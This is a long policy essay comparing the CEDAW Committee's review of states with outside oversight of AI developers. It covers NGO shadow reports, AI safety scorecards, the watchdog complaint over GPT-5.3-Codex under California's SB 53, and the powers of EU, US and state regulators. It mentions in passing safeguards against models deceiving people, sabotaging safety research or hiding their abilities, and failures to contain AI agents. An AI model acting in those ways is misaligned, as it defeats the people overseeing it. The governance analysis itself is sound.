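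In the Dutch review of February 2026, for example, the chair of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights raised pregnancy discrimination at the hearing, a Committee member asked the delegation about it, and it appeared in the concluding observations, all within three weeks.

That sequence does not prove that the institute influenced the Committee, which had made a recommendation on the same subject in 2016 and would probably have asked about it anyway. *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024) gives a clearer example of influence on a question. At Gambia's review, a representative of the country's National Human Rights Commission spoke. A Committee member, Ms Reddock, then asked whether the government would carry out the commission's recommended study of non-discriminatory family laws in other mainly Muslim countries.

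### How much the committees use what NGOs send

Takata compared how three UN committees, including CEDAW's, used information from NGOs and from national institutions. Takata went through the official summaries of hearings at each committee's three latest sessions and counted how often members openly relied on each source. NGOs had submitted reports on almost every state, and national institutions on only about half.

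CEDAW Committee members tended to give more weight to the national institutions than to NGOs, while members of the other two committees referred to both about equally. Members named the institutions but spoke of NGOs collectively, in phrases such as "the concerns expressed by non-governmental organizations". Takata infers that members consider a single institution credible but rely on NGOs only when enough of them agree. Members may also have been protecting the NGOs, since naming one can expose it to retaliation.

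These counts are a minimum, because members often cite "reliable sources" without naming them. Other researchers have compared the wording of NGO recommendations and concluding observations. Takata points out that a match may be a coincidence, because a committee can take the same point from another source or from its own previous review. Such studies therefore cannot show what share of NGO points a committee adopts because NGOs made them.

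There are better figures for a different task, the drafting of general comments, which are the Human Rights Committee's equivalent of CEDAW's general recommendations. The committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, drafts these comments in public and names its sources freely. Takata counted every reference that members made to outside submissions while they revised two drafts.

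| Draft general comment | NGO submissions | References to them | State submissions | References to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 36, on the right to life | 107 | 104 | 23 | 248 |
| No. 37, on peaceful assembly | 55 | 176 | 25 | 89 |

Takata concludes that members treated states and NGOs equally. The figures for No. 37 support this, as both groups received just over three references per submission. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the figures for No. 36, where the average state submission received almost eleven references and the average NGO submission received one. Members also relied heavily on one large organisation, Amnesty International, which accounted for 30 per cent of the NGO references in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

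Committee members can refer to a submission without adopting its point. On one paragraph of No. 37, the member leading the work presented conflicting views from Russia and a group of Latin American NGOs, then proposed wording halfway between them.

### The objection that nobody has checked the claims

When the UN's treaty committees began work, their members argued fiercely over whether they could use information from outside sources. According to Takata, some members, mainly from the Eastern bloc, distrusted such sources in general, and critics accused NGOs of bias against communist and developing countries. NGOs could contact members only unofficially, and members were advised not to mention NGO documents at hearings. Attitudes softened during the 1980s, and the committees officially recognised NGO participation in the 1990s.

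Part of the objection is still sound. No central body assesses whether an NGO is reliable, whereas national institutions go through international accreditation. Some countries have few local NGOs that can report what is happening, and international NGOs are selective about where they work. A committee that relied too much on international NGOs could also appear to impose foreign priorities.

Takata gives the usual reply, which is that committees should use NGO information where it converges and not treat one group's account as definitive. This works if the groups collected their evidence separately, but five NGOs quoting the same faulty survey are no more reliable than one.

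A better reply is that the government can answer an NGO's claims. If an NGO says no employer has paid a fine for dismissing a pregnant worker, the labour ministry can produce the list of fines. The Committee can therefore ask a question on weaker evidence than it would need for a finding. It also has no good reason to demand proof from NGOs while accepting a government's statistics unchecked.

Governments sometimes respond harshly. In a complaint against Germany before the committee on racial discrimination, the German national human rights institution submitted a legal opinion. The government called the institution's views "wrong and deplorable" but also set out detailed counterarguments, which Takata considers a useful contribution to the case.

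The private lunch briefing fits this reply less well, because the government hears only the NGO claims that members turn into questions. If a claim influences the concluding observations without coming up at the hearing, the government has had no fair chance to dispute it.

### Falling attendance and the risk of reprisals

Far fewer NGOs than usual travelled to the CEDAW Committee's June 2025 session, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific. The UN did not confirm the session until almost a week after the deadline for shadow reports, so NGOs had to commit resources without knowing whether it would take place. The short notice affected marginalised groups most, including Indigenous women, women with disabilities and sex workers.

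*At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission to the UN by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other NGOs, includes attendance figures published by other committees. The number of organisations that briefed the Committee against Torture privately fell from 111 in 2023 to 65 in 2025. Participation at the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell from 220 in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Part of the decline may reflect the UN's cuts to meetings in 2025.

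Online briefings would help, but NGOs have had no access to them during formal sessions since January 2024. The UN still lets governments join their dialogues remotely, so a ministry with a travel budget can take part from its own capital while a small NGO has to pay for a flight to Geneva.

Some NGOs also stay away because they fear punishment at home. *At a Crossroads* describes this fear as acute in many countries, especially under increasingly authoritarian governments. Speaking at the public meeting is risky because officials from the speaker's own country may be in the room. IWRAW Asia Pacific asks groups with security concerns to contact it beforehand. A member of its team can then read the statement for them while its authors wait by the phone to answer questions.

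Anonymity protects an NGO but makes its claims harder to test, because the government and the public cannot judge the source. The same is true of anonymous whistleblowers at companies.

### Three scorecards for AI developers

The closest AI counterpart to a shadow report is a scorecard, in which outsiders judge several companies against a list of promises or good practices. Three such scorecards together cover most of the leading developers.

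The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks fell due. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026.

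| | Seoul Tracker | White House study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Standard | The Seoul commitments | 30 indicators taken from the White House text | 37 indicators of safety practice |
| Evidence | Published policies, and conduct where there is evidence of it | Companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 | Public documents, safety benchmarks, journalism and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026 |
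| Method | A letter grade for each company | Yes or no on each indicator, from two independent scorers | Average of letter grades from a panel of seven experts |
| Highest score | Anthropic, B- | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest score | Six companies, F | Apple, 13% | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

The tracker is the closest to a simple compliance check. The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled their whole Seoul promise, though some of the ten, such as Meta, had published a framework. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better policies.

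In the White House study, the average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored highest, all above 70 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed two months later averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that making the promise changed anything.

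The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the broadest scope and the harshest grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios put this finding in the headline of its article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

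### What the scores measure

A zero in the White House study means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could protect its models well, publish nothing about it and score zero for security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies making such public promises should show how they keep them.

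A high score can be misleading too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For consistency, the scorers gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, which is generous to companies with mixed records.

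The AI Safety Index has a similar problem with disclosure. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety.

Part of the index avoids this problem, because four of the nine indicators for current harms are safety benchmarks, standard tests of how a model behaves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F for risk assessment, a grade that depends heavily on what they disclosed, but a C- for current harms, higher than Meta's D-. The comparison is rough because the current-harms grade also covers privacy and military use, but it suggests that some companies behave better than their documents imply. Testing a public model is the closest these scorecards come to an NGO's own survey, though outsiders can learn much more with deeper access.

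Agreement among scorecards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among NGOs that did separate fieldwork. SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. SaferAI also gave the index its indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence it had collected. The index panel did its own grading, but when two reviewers read the same company documents, any mistake in those documents will affect both reviews.

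### Errors in the scorecards

Outside critics make mistakes as well. Wang and colleagues put companies' average score for protecting their models' learned parameters at 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. Readers can work out that 17 per cent is right. With three indicators and sixteen companies, 48 points were available. Eleven companies scored zero, and three got the highest score of two points each. The other two must have scored one point each, which brings the total to 8 points out of 48, or 17 per cent.

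The AI Safety Index contains a similar slip. Its summary says that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, but the best grade in its table is a D+.

Neither error changes the overall picture, but both show why scorers should publish their working. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with a justification and references for each, so a company can dispute a single point. They also reported that their two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the decisions. Index reviewers can weight the indicators within each area as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that got a D can read the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but cannot recalculate the grade.

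### A survey that companies can ignore

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. The questionnaire is the closest thing AI developers have to the Committee's list of issues, because outsiders choose the questions.

Answering is voluntary. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had taken part for the first time in the previous edition. Five of the nine answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute publishes the answers in full and counts participation as one of its indicators, so not answering can lower a company's grade.

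This is a sensible way to get answers without legal powers, and it has worked on the companies that care about their reputation for safety. It has less effect on a company that expects to fail anyway, and three of the four that did not answer got an F overall.

Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This indicator is harder to defend, because a company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose that policy. A CEDAW shadow report may also argue for new laws, but the Committee can ignore the advocacy and use the facts, whereas an index combines both in one grade.

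### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

The Midas Project's argument had three steps:

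1. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

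OpenAI accepted the second step but disputed the first. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and internal experts had confirmed this judgement. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

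Critics challenged both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

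Outsiders can judge the dispute over wording because the framework is public. Even if OpenAI's reading is reasonable, its position is awkward because it explained the rule only when it released the model the rule applied to. The dispute over autonomy, however, depends partly on internal tests and expert opinions, so the Midas Project could show that OpenAI's evidence was incomplete but not that its conclusion was wrong.

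The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, about OpenAI's Astra models. It claimed that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check because anyone can look for the documents.

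California later took action against OpenAI, but no court has ruled on whether the company broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. At the end of September, the attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a breach involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its safety claims were deceptive and that its models could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

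The lawsuit's subject overlaps with the Midas Project's complaints, but the overlap does not show that the complaints prompted the lawsuit. The attorney general could have developed the same concerns through the Hugging Face investigation.

### Who writes, who pays and who has to answer

The main difference between the two systems is in what happens after a critic publishes. The table compares the three kinds of outside report.

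| | CEDAW shadow report | AI scorecard | SB 53 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical author | Women's rights group or coalition | Nonprofit or university researchers | Watchdog nonprofit |
| Official recipient | The Committee | None | California's attorney general |
| Does the recipient have to answer the author? | No | – | No |
| Does the party under review have to answer? | The Committee puts questions to the government, which can still avoid them | No | Only if the attorney general takes it up |

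Officials sometimes read the scorecards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions the Seoul Tracker. But nobody then asked the ten companies to explain themselves at a hearing. A shadow report can be much shorter and less polished than the AI Safety Index and still have more effect on a particular point, because a Committee member can ask a minister about it the following week.

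A critic is most likely to get a response when a company has made its promise to a specific official. When OpenAI restructured, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One was that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. *Update* (2026), by the civil-society campaign Not For Private Gain, revisited those agreements in September. The obvious officials for the campaigners to write to were the two attorneys general, who had obtained the promises themselves.

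NGOs that take part in CEDAW reviews often pay for their own travel and have little money to spare, which favours larger organisations. For AI scorecards, the greater concern is that the scorer may have ties to a company or a cause. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write one of the frameworks it scored. The Future of Life Institute chose its panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it asks companies about their financial ties to outside evaluators, but it does not name its own donors in its account of the method.

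The people involved also overlap. Encode's general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework in February, and Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven index reviewers in June. This does not make the grades unfair, and panels need people who follow the subject closely. But OpenAI could still reasonably want to know about the connection and the institute's donors before accepting a C.

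A reviewing body for AI could ask every group that submits a report to declare its funders and any ties to AI companies. It could then send each company any points that are backed by checkable evidence or that several groups established independently, and publish the company's reply next to each point. A word limit like CEDAW's would also help, because a company can easily answer the weakest page of a 120-page report and ignore the rest.

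## What a reviewing body can do when commitments are broken

The CEDAW Committee can, by its own decision, do no more than investigate and publish what it finds. It cannot fine a government, strike down a law or expel a state from the treaty. Several public authorities have stronger powers over AI developers, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the government acted because of what the models could do, and nobody had found that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

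### The Committee's powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Who can start it | States covered | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | The Committee, after each review | All 189 parties to CEDAW | Published findings that do not bind the state |
| Follow-up | The Committee | All 189 | Grades for action and for information |
| Individual complaint | A victim, or someone acting for her | The 116 parties to the Optional Protocol | Non-binding views on one case |
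| Inquiry | The Committee, if it has reliable information about grave or systematic violations | Parties to the protocol that have not opted out of inquiries | An investigation and non-binding findings |
| Dispute under Article 29 | Another state party | Parties that have not exempted themselves | A binding decision by arbitrators or the International Court of Justice |

Only the last procedure can end in a binding decision, and the Committee has no part in it.

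According to the United Nations' *Text of the Optional Protocol to the Convention*, an article-by-article summary, complaints under the protocol must be in writing and cannot be anonymous, and the victim must already have tried the remedies available at home. The Committee considers the documents in closed meetings. Meanwhile, it can urgently ask the state to protect the victim from irreparable harm, which is its closest equivalent to an injunction. Once the Committee issues its views, the state has six months to respond.

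Few women used the procedure in its early years. By July 2010 the Committee had registered 25 cases and decided 14, according to Connors. It rejected eight of those as inadmissible, so it gave its views on the substance of only six complaints. Campaigners who had expected many more cases were disappointed.

These few decisions still had some influence because courts with stronger powers used them. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the Committee's views in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), when it held that Turkey had failed to protect a woman and her mother from the woman's violent husband. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Mexico in 2009 and ordered reparations, drawing on the Committee's inquiry into the killings of women in Ciudad Juárez, the only inquiry the Committee had conducted by 2010. Even without powers of its own, a reviewer of AI developers could be useful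 in the same way, by building a record for a court or regulator.

States cannot make reservations to the protocol. Connors explains that this rule was controversial, but that negotiators accepted it because so many states had made sweeping reservations to CEDAW itself. A state can still refuse the inquiry procedure when it joins. Only Bangladesh, Belize and Colombia had done so by 2010, and a later list adds Cuba and Tajikistan. Perhaps so few have refused because the Committee still needs a state's permission to visit.

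### Poland's abortion law, from allegation to vote

The CEDAW Committee's inquiry into abortion in Poland took more than five years from the first allegation to the published findings. Most of the dates below come from the Committee's report, *Inquiry concerning Poland conducted under article 8 of the Optional Protocol* (2024).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2019 | Three NGOs alleged grave and systematic violations |
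| 8 February 2021 | Poland denied any breach and said it did not plan to revise its law |
| 22 February 2022 | Poland agreed in principle to a visit |
| 1 September 2022 | Poland accepted the visit |
| 20 November to 2 December 2022 | Two Committee members visited |
| February 2024 | The Committee adopted its report, and Poland had six months to respond |
| August 2024 | The Committee published its findings |
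| 20 October 2026 | The lower house of parliament voted to relax the law |

Poland had argued that abortion was already lawful when a pregnancy endangered a woman's life or health, or resulted from a crime. The visitors found that the health exception often failed in practice. Hospitals had no official guidance on what counted as a threat to health, and doctors were afraid of acting too early. Some waited until a patient had sepsis. Some hospitals demanded two psychiatric certificates, or one from a Catholic psychologist, before accepting a threat to mental health. The Committee concluded that inadequate care seemed to have directly caused the deaths of seven women.

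None of this was in the text of the law, so a state report that quoted the law accurately would have left it out. The visitors learned it by interviewing doctors, officials and women who had sought abortions. They also obtained figures from the prosecutor's office, which had examined 426 cases of illegal help with an abortion between 2018 and 2022 and secured 40 convictions. This is much closer to verification than anything in the ordinary reporting cycle, although the Committee often writes that its members "were informed" of something without saying by whom.

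The legal conclusions are easier to dispute than the facts. CEDAW does not mention abortion, so the Committee relied on the articles on health care and on the right to decide the number and spacing of one's children, read together with its own general recommendations. Poland argued that states have the sovereign right to protect unborn life from conception. Someone who agreed with Poland could still be appalled that doctors waited for sepsis when the law already allowed them to act. The Committee's recommendations cover both matters. It told Poland to adopt medical protocols and suspend prosecutions, but also to recognise abortion as a fundamental right.

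The Center for Reproductive Rights (2024), one of the three NGOs that brought the case, argues that Poland accepted a binding duty to remedy in good faith any grave and systematic violations the Committee identified. But the protocol requires only that a state respond to the findings within six months, which Poland (2024) did in a 28-page document.

Some changes followed. In August 2024 the prosecutor general and the health minister issued new guidelines on abortion (Amnesty International, 2025), although parliament had rejected a bill the month before to decriminalise helping someone get an abortion. The Council of Europe said that legal abortions doubled in 2024 and that complaints to the Polish authorities about doctors' refusals on grounds of conscience had ceased (Reuters, *European rights body says abortion refusal complaints in Poland have ceased*, 2026).

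The inquiry may be partly responsible for the guidelines, since the government issued them months after receiving the findings. But a more liberal coalition had taken office in late 2023 with plans to ease the restrictions, and an earlier health minister had promised new guidelines after one of the seven deaths.

Changing the law took longer. In *One Year On, Poland Has Yet to Act on UN Recommendations* (2025), the Center for Reproductive Rights complained that reform bills were still stuck in a parliamentary commission. Meduza's *Polish lower house votes to partially decriminalize abortion* (2026) reports that the lower house voted in October 2026 to end prison sentences for doctors and midwives who perform abortions with the woman's consent, and to allow abortion for severe fetal abnormalities. The president was expected to veto both bills, according to Jamaica Observer's *Polish parliament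 votes to liberalise abortion rights* (2026). Euronews' *Poland’s abortion reforms would leave it an EU outlier, even if passed* (2026) notes that even if he signed them, Poland's rules would remain among the strictest in the EU.

An inquiry at this pace would be almost useless for AI. A developer releasing a model every three months would release about 21 between the first allegation and the published findings.

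### Afghanistan and the limits of review

The Committee reviewed Afghanistan in 2025, almost four years after the Taliban took power. It expressed profound concern about the institutionalised torture and ill-treatment of women and the exclusion of girls from school, according to a UN press release republished by Scoop (*UN CEDAW Committee Publishes Findings On Afghanistan, Botswana, Chad, Fiji, Ireland, Mexico*, 2025). It urged "the de facto authorities" to lift all bans on education and to revoke a 2024 decree that allowed women to be beaten or stoned to death.

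The Taliban have lifted no restrictions on women in nearly five years, according to Just Security's *For Women and Girls in Afghanistan, Now Is the Moment*. They have added more, including a decree that lets families marry off girls of any age. In Afghanistan the Committee had none of what it could rely on in Poland, where officials answered letters, parliament could change the law and an election changed the government. Most governments do not recognise the Taliban as a government.

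Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have therefore turned to Article 29. They invoked it in September 2024, and if the dispute reaches the International Court of Justice it will be the first case there under CEDAW. The article sets out three steps:

1. The states must try to negotiate.
2. If negotiation fails, either side can request arbitration.
3. If they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either side can go to the Court.

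After more than 22 months, the four states had not moved beyond the first step. Just Security argues that this is too slow, because the Court has accepted shorter negotiations under other treaties. Belgium, for example, sent Senegal four messages over about six months in a dispute under the torture convention. The article's Syria example fits less well, because by its own figures the Netherlands spent about 25 months on that dispute before it and Canada requested arbitration.

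Just Security's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. When NGOs asked for updates, the four governments largely refused to give details, saying they had to protect good-faith negotiations. They could have said whether they had sent diplomatic notes or proposed meetings without revealing the contents. The difficulty of talking to the Taliban is also a weak explanation for the delay, because in June 2026 Germany and the Netherlands supported EU talks with Taliban representatives about deporting Afghans.

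The treaty's strongest power therefore depends on governments that have other dealings with the state they accuse. A government would have a similar conflict of interest if it bought a developer's models or wanted its own AI industry to stay ahead of another country's.

Many states have also rejected Article 29, the dispute clause. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* counts 38, about a fifth of the parties.

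### Reviewers chosen by the states they review

The states parties elect the Committee by secret ballot under Article 17 of CEDAW (1979). Each state can nominate one of its own nationals, and a winning candidate needs an absolute majority of the states present and voting. The treaty calls for experts "of high moral standing and competence" and fair geographical representation, but nobody outside the governments vets the candidates.

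States filled 12 of the committee's 23 seats at the latest election, on 26 June 2026. Eight of the winners were sitting members, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Results of the CEDAW Elections 2026* (2026). The 12 come from countries as different as Canada, Cuba, Egypt and Estonia.

Committee members may be tempted to go easy on governments that can affect their re-election, and their own government has much more influence over it than any other. A member who wants another term normally needs that government to nominate them again, whereas one offended government among up to 189 voters can do little harm in a secret ballot. If a member leaves early, the member's own government also chooses the replacement, subject to the Committee's approval. Guidelines that the chairs of the treaty bodies endorsed in 2012 reduce the problem by keeping members out of reviews of their own countries, but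 a government can still drop an expert whose general views it dislikes.

The Committee's treatment of Poland suggests that its members are willing to offend a government, and the election results suggest that members don't automatically lose their seats for criticizing one. But the list of winners leaves out the sitting members whose governments did not renominate them, and we would learn the most about independence from those cases.

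This arrangement would work much worse for AI. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks elected their reviewers, each would have one vote in twelve, and all would have a similar interest in lenient reviewers. Outside evaluators such as METR already depend on companies for access, so a developer that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one. Someone other than the companies should appoint the reviewers, each for a single long term so that none has to seek reappointment.

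### What the EU can do to a developer

The AI Office at the European Commission is the strongest candidate for the Committee's role. The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through the company's programming interface or to the source code.
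- It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. It could also be fined for refusing access for an evaluation. By contrast, after Poland agreed in principle to a visit, the Committee had to wait more than six months for final acceptance, and could have done nothing if Poland had refused.

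The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. A company could also avoid the rules for a particular model by not offering it in the EU, although it would lose a large market.

The Commission enforces the Act, not every promise a company has made. A developer's safety framework matters mainly because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice treats a framework as the way to do it. If a company dropped a promise that went beyond the Act, the Commission might have no grounds to object. It also has no duty to publish regular findings on each developer, so the public may never learn what the AI Office thought of a report that satisfied it.

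### California and New York

The American state laws carry weaker penalties but tie them more directly to companies' own promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, once it takes effect, will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

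For a frontier developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a million-dollar fine is about 26 minutes' revenue. An investigation may worry the company more than the fine, because an attorney general can demand internal documents that no outside critic could obtain. California's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI are the most forceful enforcement of safety claims so far.

State enforcement also faces federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to discourage state AI regulation and directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If Congress passed such a law without an equivalent duty, California could lose its power to hold developers to their frameworks.

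Other critics think the existing duties are too weak. At a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, backed by the power to investigate serious incidents. This would give a regulator something like the Committee's inquiry procedure, but without needing the company's consent.

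### The US release controls of 2026

The US government had been testing frontier models before release since 2024, but only with the developers' agreement. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran these tests with Anthropic and OpenAI, and other leading companies joined later. The government's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

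The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out most of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order calls for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and disclaims any licensing requirement |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdraws them from public use |
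| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the framework but does not publish it |

Export controls normally keep foreigners from getting sensitive technology. According to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), the June directive was aimed at foreigners' use of the models. Fable was the public version of Mythos (Brennan Center, 2026), and a company that offers a model to anyone with an internet connection cannot easily keep every foreigner out. An export rule could therefore end access for Americans as well.

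The order's disclaimer had a legal reason. According to a separate article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system unless it relied on an existing law or persuaded Congress to pass a new one. By using export controls, the government got much of the effect of a licence without announcing a licensing system.

People with quite different politics reached this conclusion. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. The administration's defenders could fairly reply that a model with unusual hacking abilities may need a response before Congress can pass a law. Even the Center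 for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The secrecy is harder to defend. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so these are not two independent critics. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence work, so people may suspect that it was punishing the company. A published standard and written reasons would not remove that suspicion, but they would let outsiders test it.

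The US government can restrict a model's release in a day, which the Committee could never do, but it lacks almost everything that makes the Committee a reviewer. It has no standard that companies can look up, no deadline for NGOs to submit evidence, and no published findings. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still lose permission to release a model, or break several without any response from the government.

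### International bodies without powers over companies

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, like those of the CEDAW Committee, are experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so the panel does not review particular companies and cannot tell one that it has broken a commitment.

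The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is closer to the commitments companies made at Seoul. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A reviewer would struggle to find a breach, because a company can usually say that outside testing was not appropriate.

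The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only one of the three with a reporting duty like CEDAW's. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. But the reports go to a conference of the parties, made up of government representatives. CEDAW's drafters rejected that arrangement when they chose independent experts over the Commission on the Status of Women. The convention also places its duties on states, so a developer would appear in the reports only if its government chose to include it.

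### Which bodies are stronger than the Committee

| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Can it punish or stop the party under review? | Does it publish regular findings on each party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAW Committee | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Office, with the Commission | Yes | Yes, through fines, restrictions and recalls | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, if a court agrees | No |
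| US Commerce Department | Unclear, because the framework is secret | Yes, through export controls | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No | No | Not on companies |

The EU's AI Office is clearly stronger than the Committee, and so is California's attorney general for companies the state law covers. The Commerce Department can act fastest and most drastically, but its secrecy makes it the worst model for a reviewer. The UN panel and the Paris Call are weaker than the Committee because neither can examine a named party's record. The Council of Europe's convention is also weaker because governments will read one another's reports.

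The last column shows why a committee without powers could be worth having. An attorney general takes up only a few cases, whereas the Committee asks every state that comes before it about the whole treaty. A standing reviewer could do the same for developers and send its findings to the AI Office and the attorneys general, who could then demand the documents the reviewer had failed to obtain. The Inter-American Court's use of the Ciudad Juárez inquiry suggests that this division of labour can work, provided the reviewer publishes its evidence as well as its conclusions.

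## Whether periodic review changes conduct

Two statistical studies, one on CEDAW and one on torture, found that governments that go through repeated UN reviews tend to improve their human rights records somewhat, while a single review does little. The studies cannot fully separate the effect of the reviews from the goodwill of the governments that take part. For AI developers, the evidence is limited to a handful of cases, in which companies changed their documents more readily than their decisions.

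### The effect on women's rights

Creamer and Simmons (2018), in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, used the history of reporting to the CEDAW Committee to estimate the effect of the process on women's rights, and found it was significant and positive. This surprised scholars, who had mostly dismissed the reports as whitewash.

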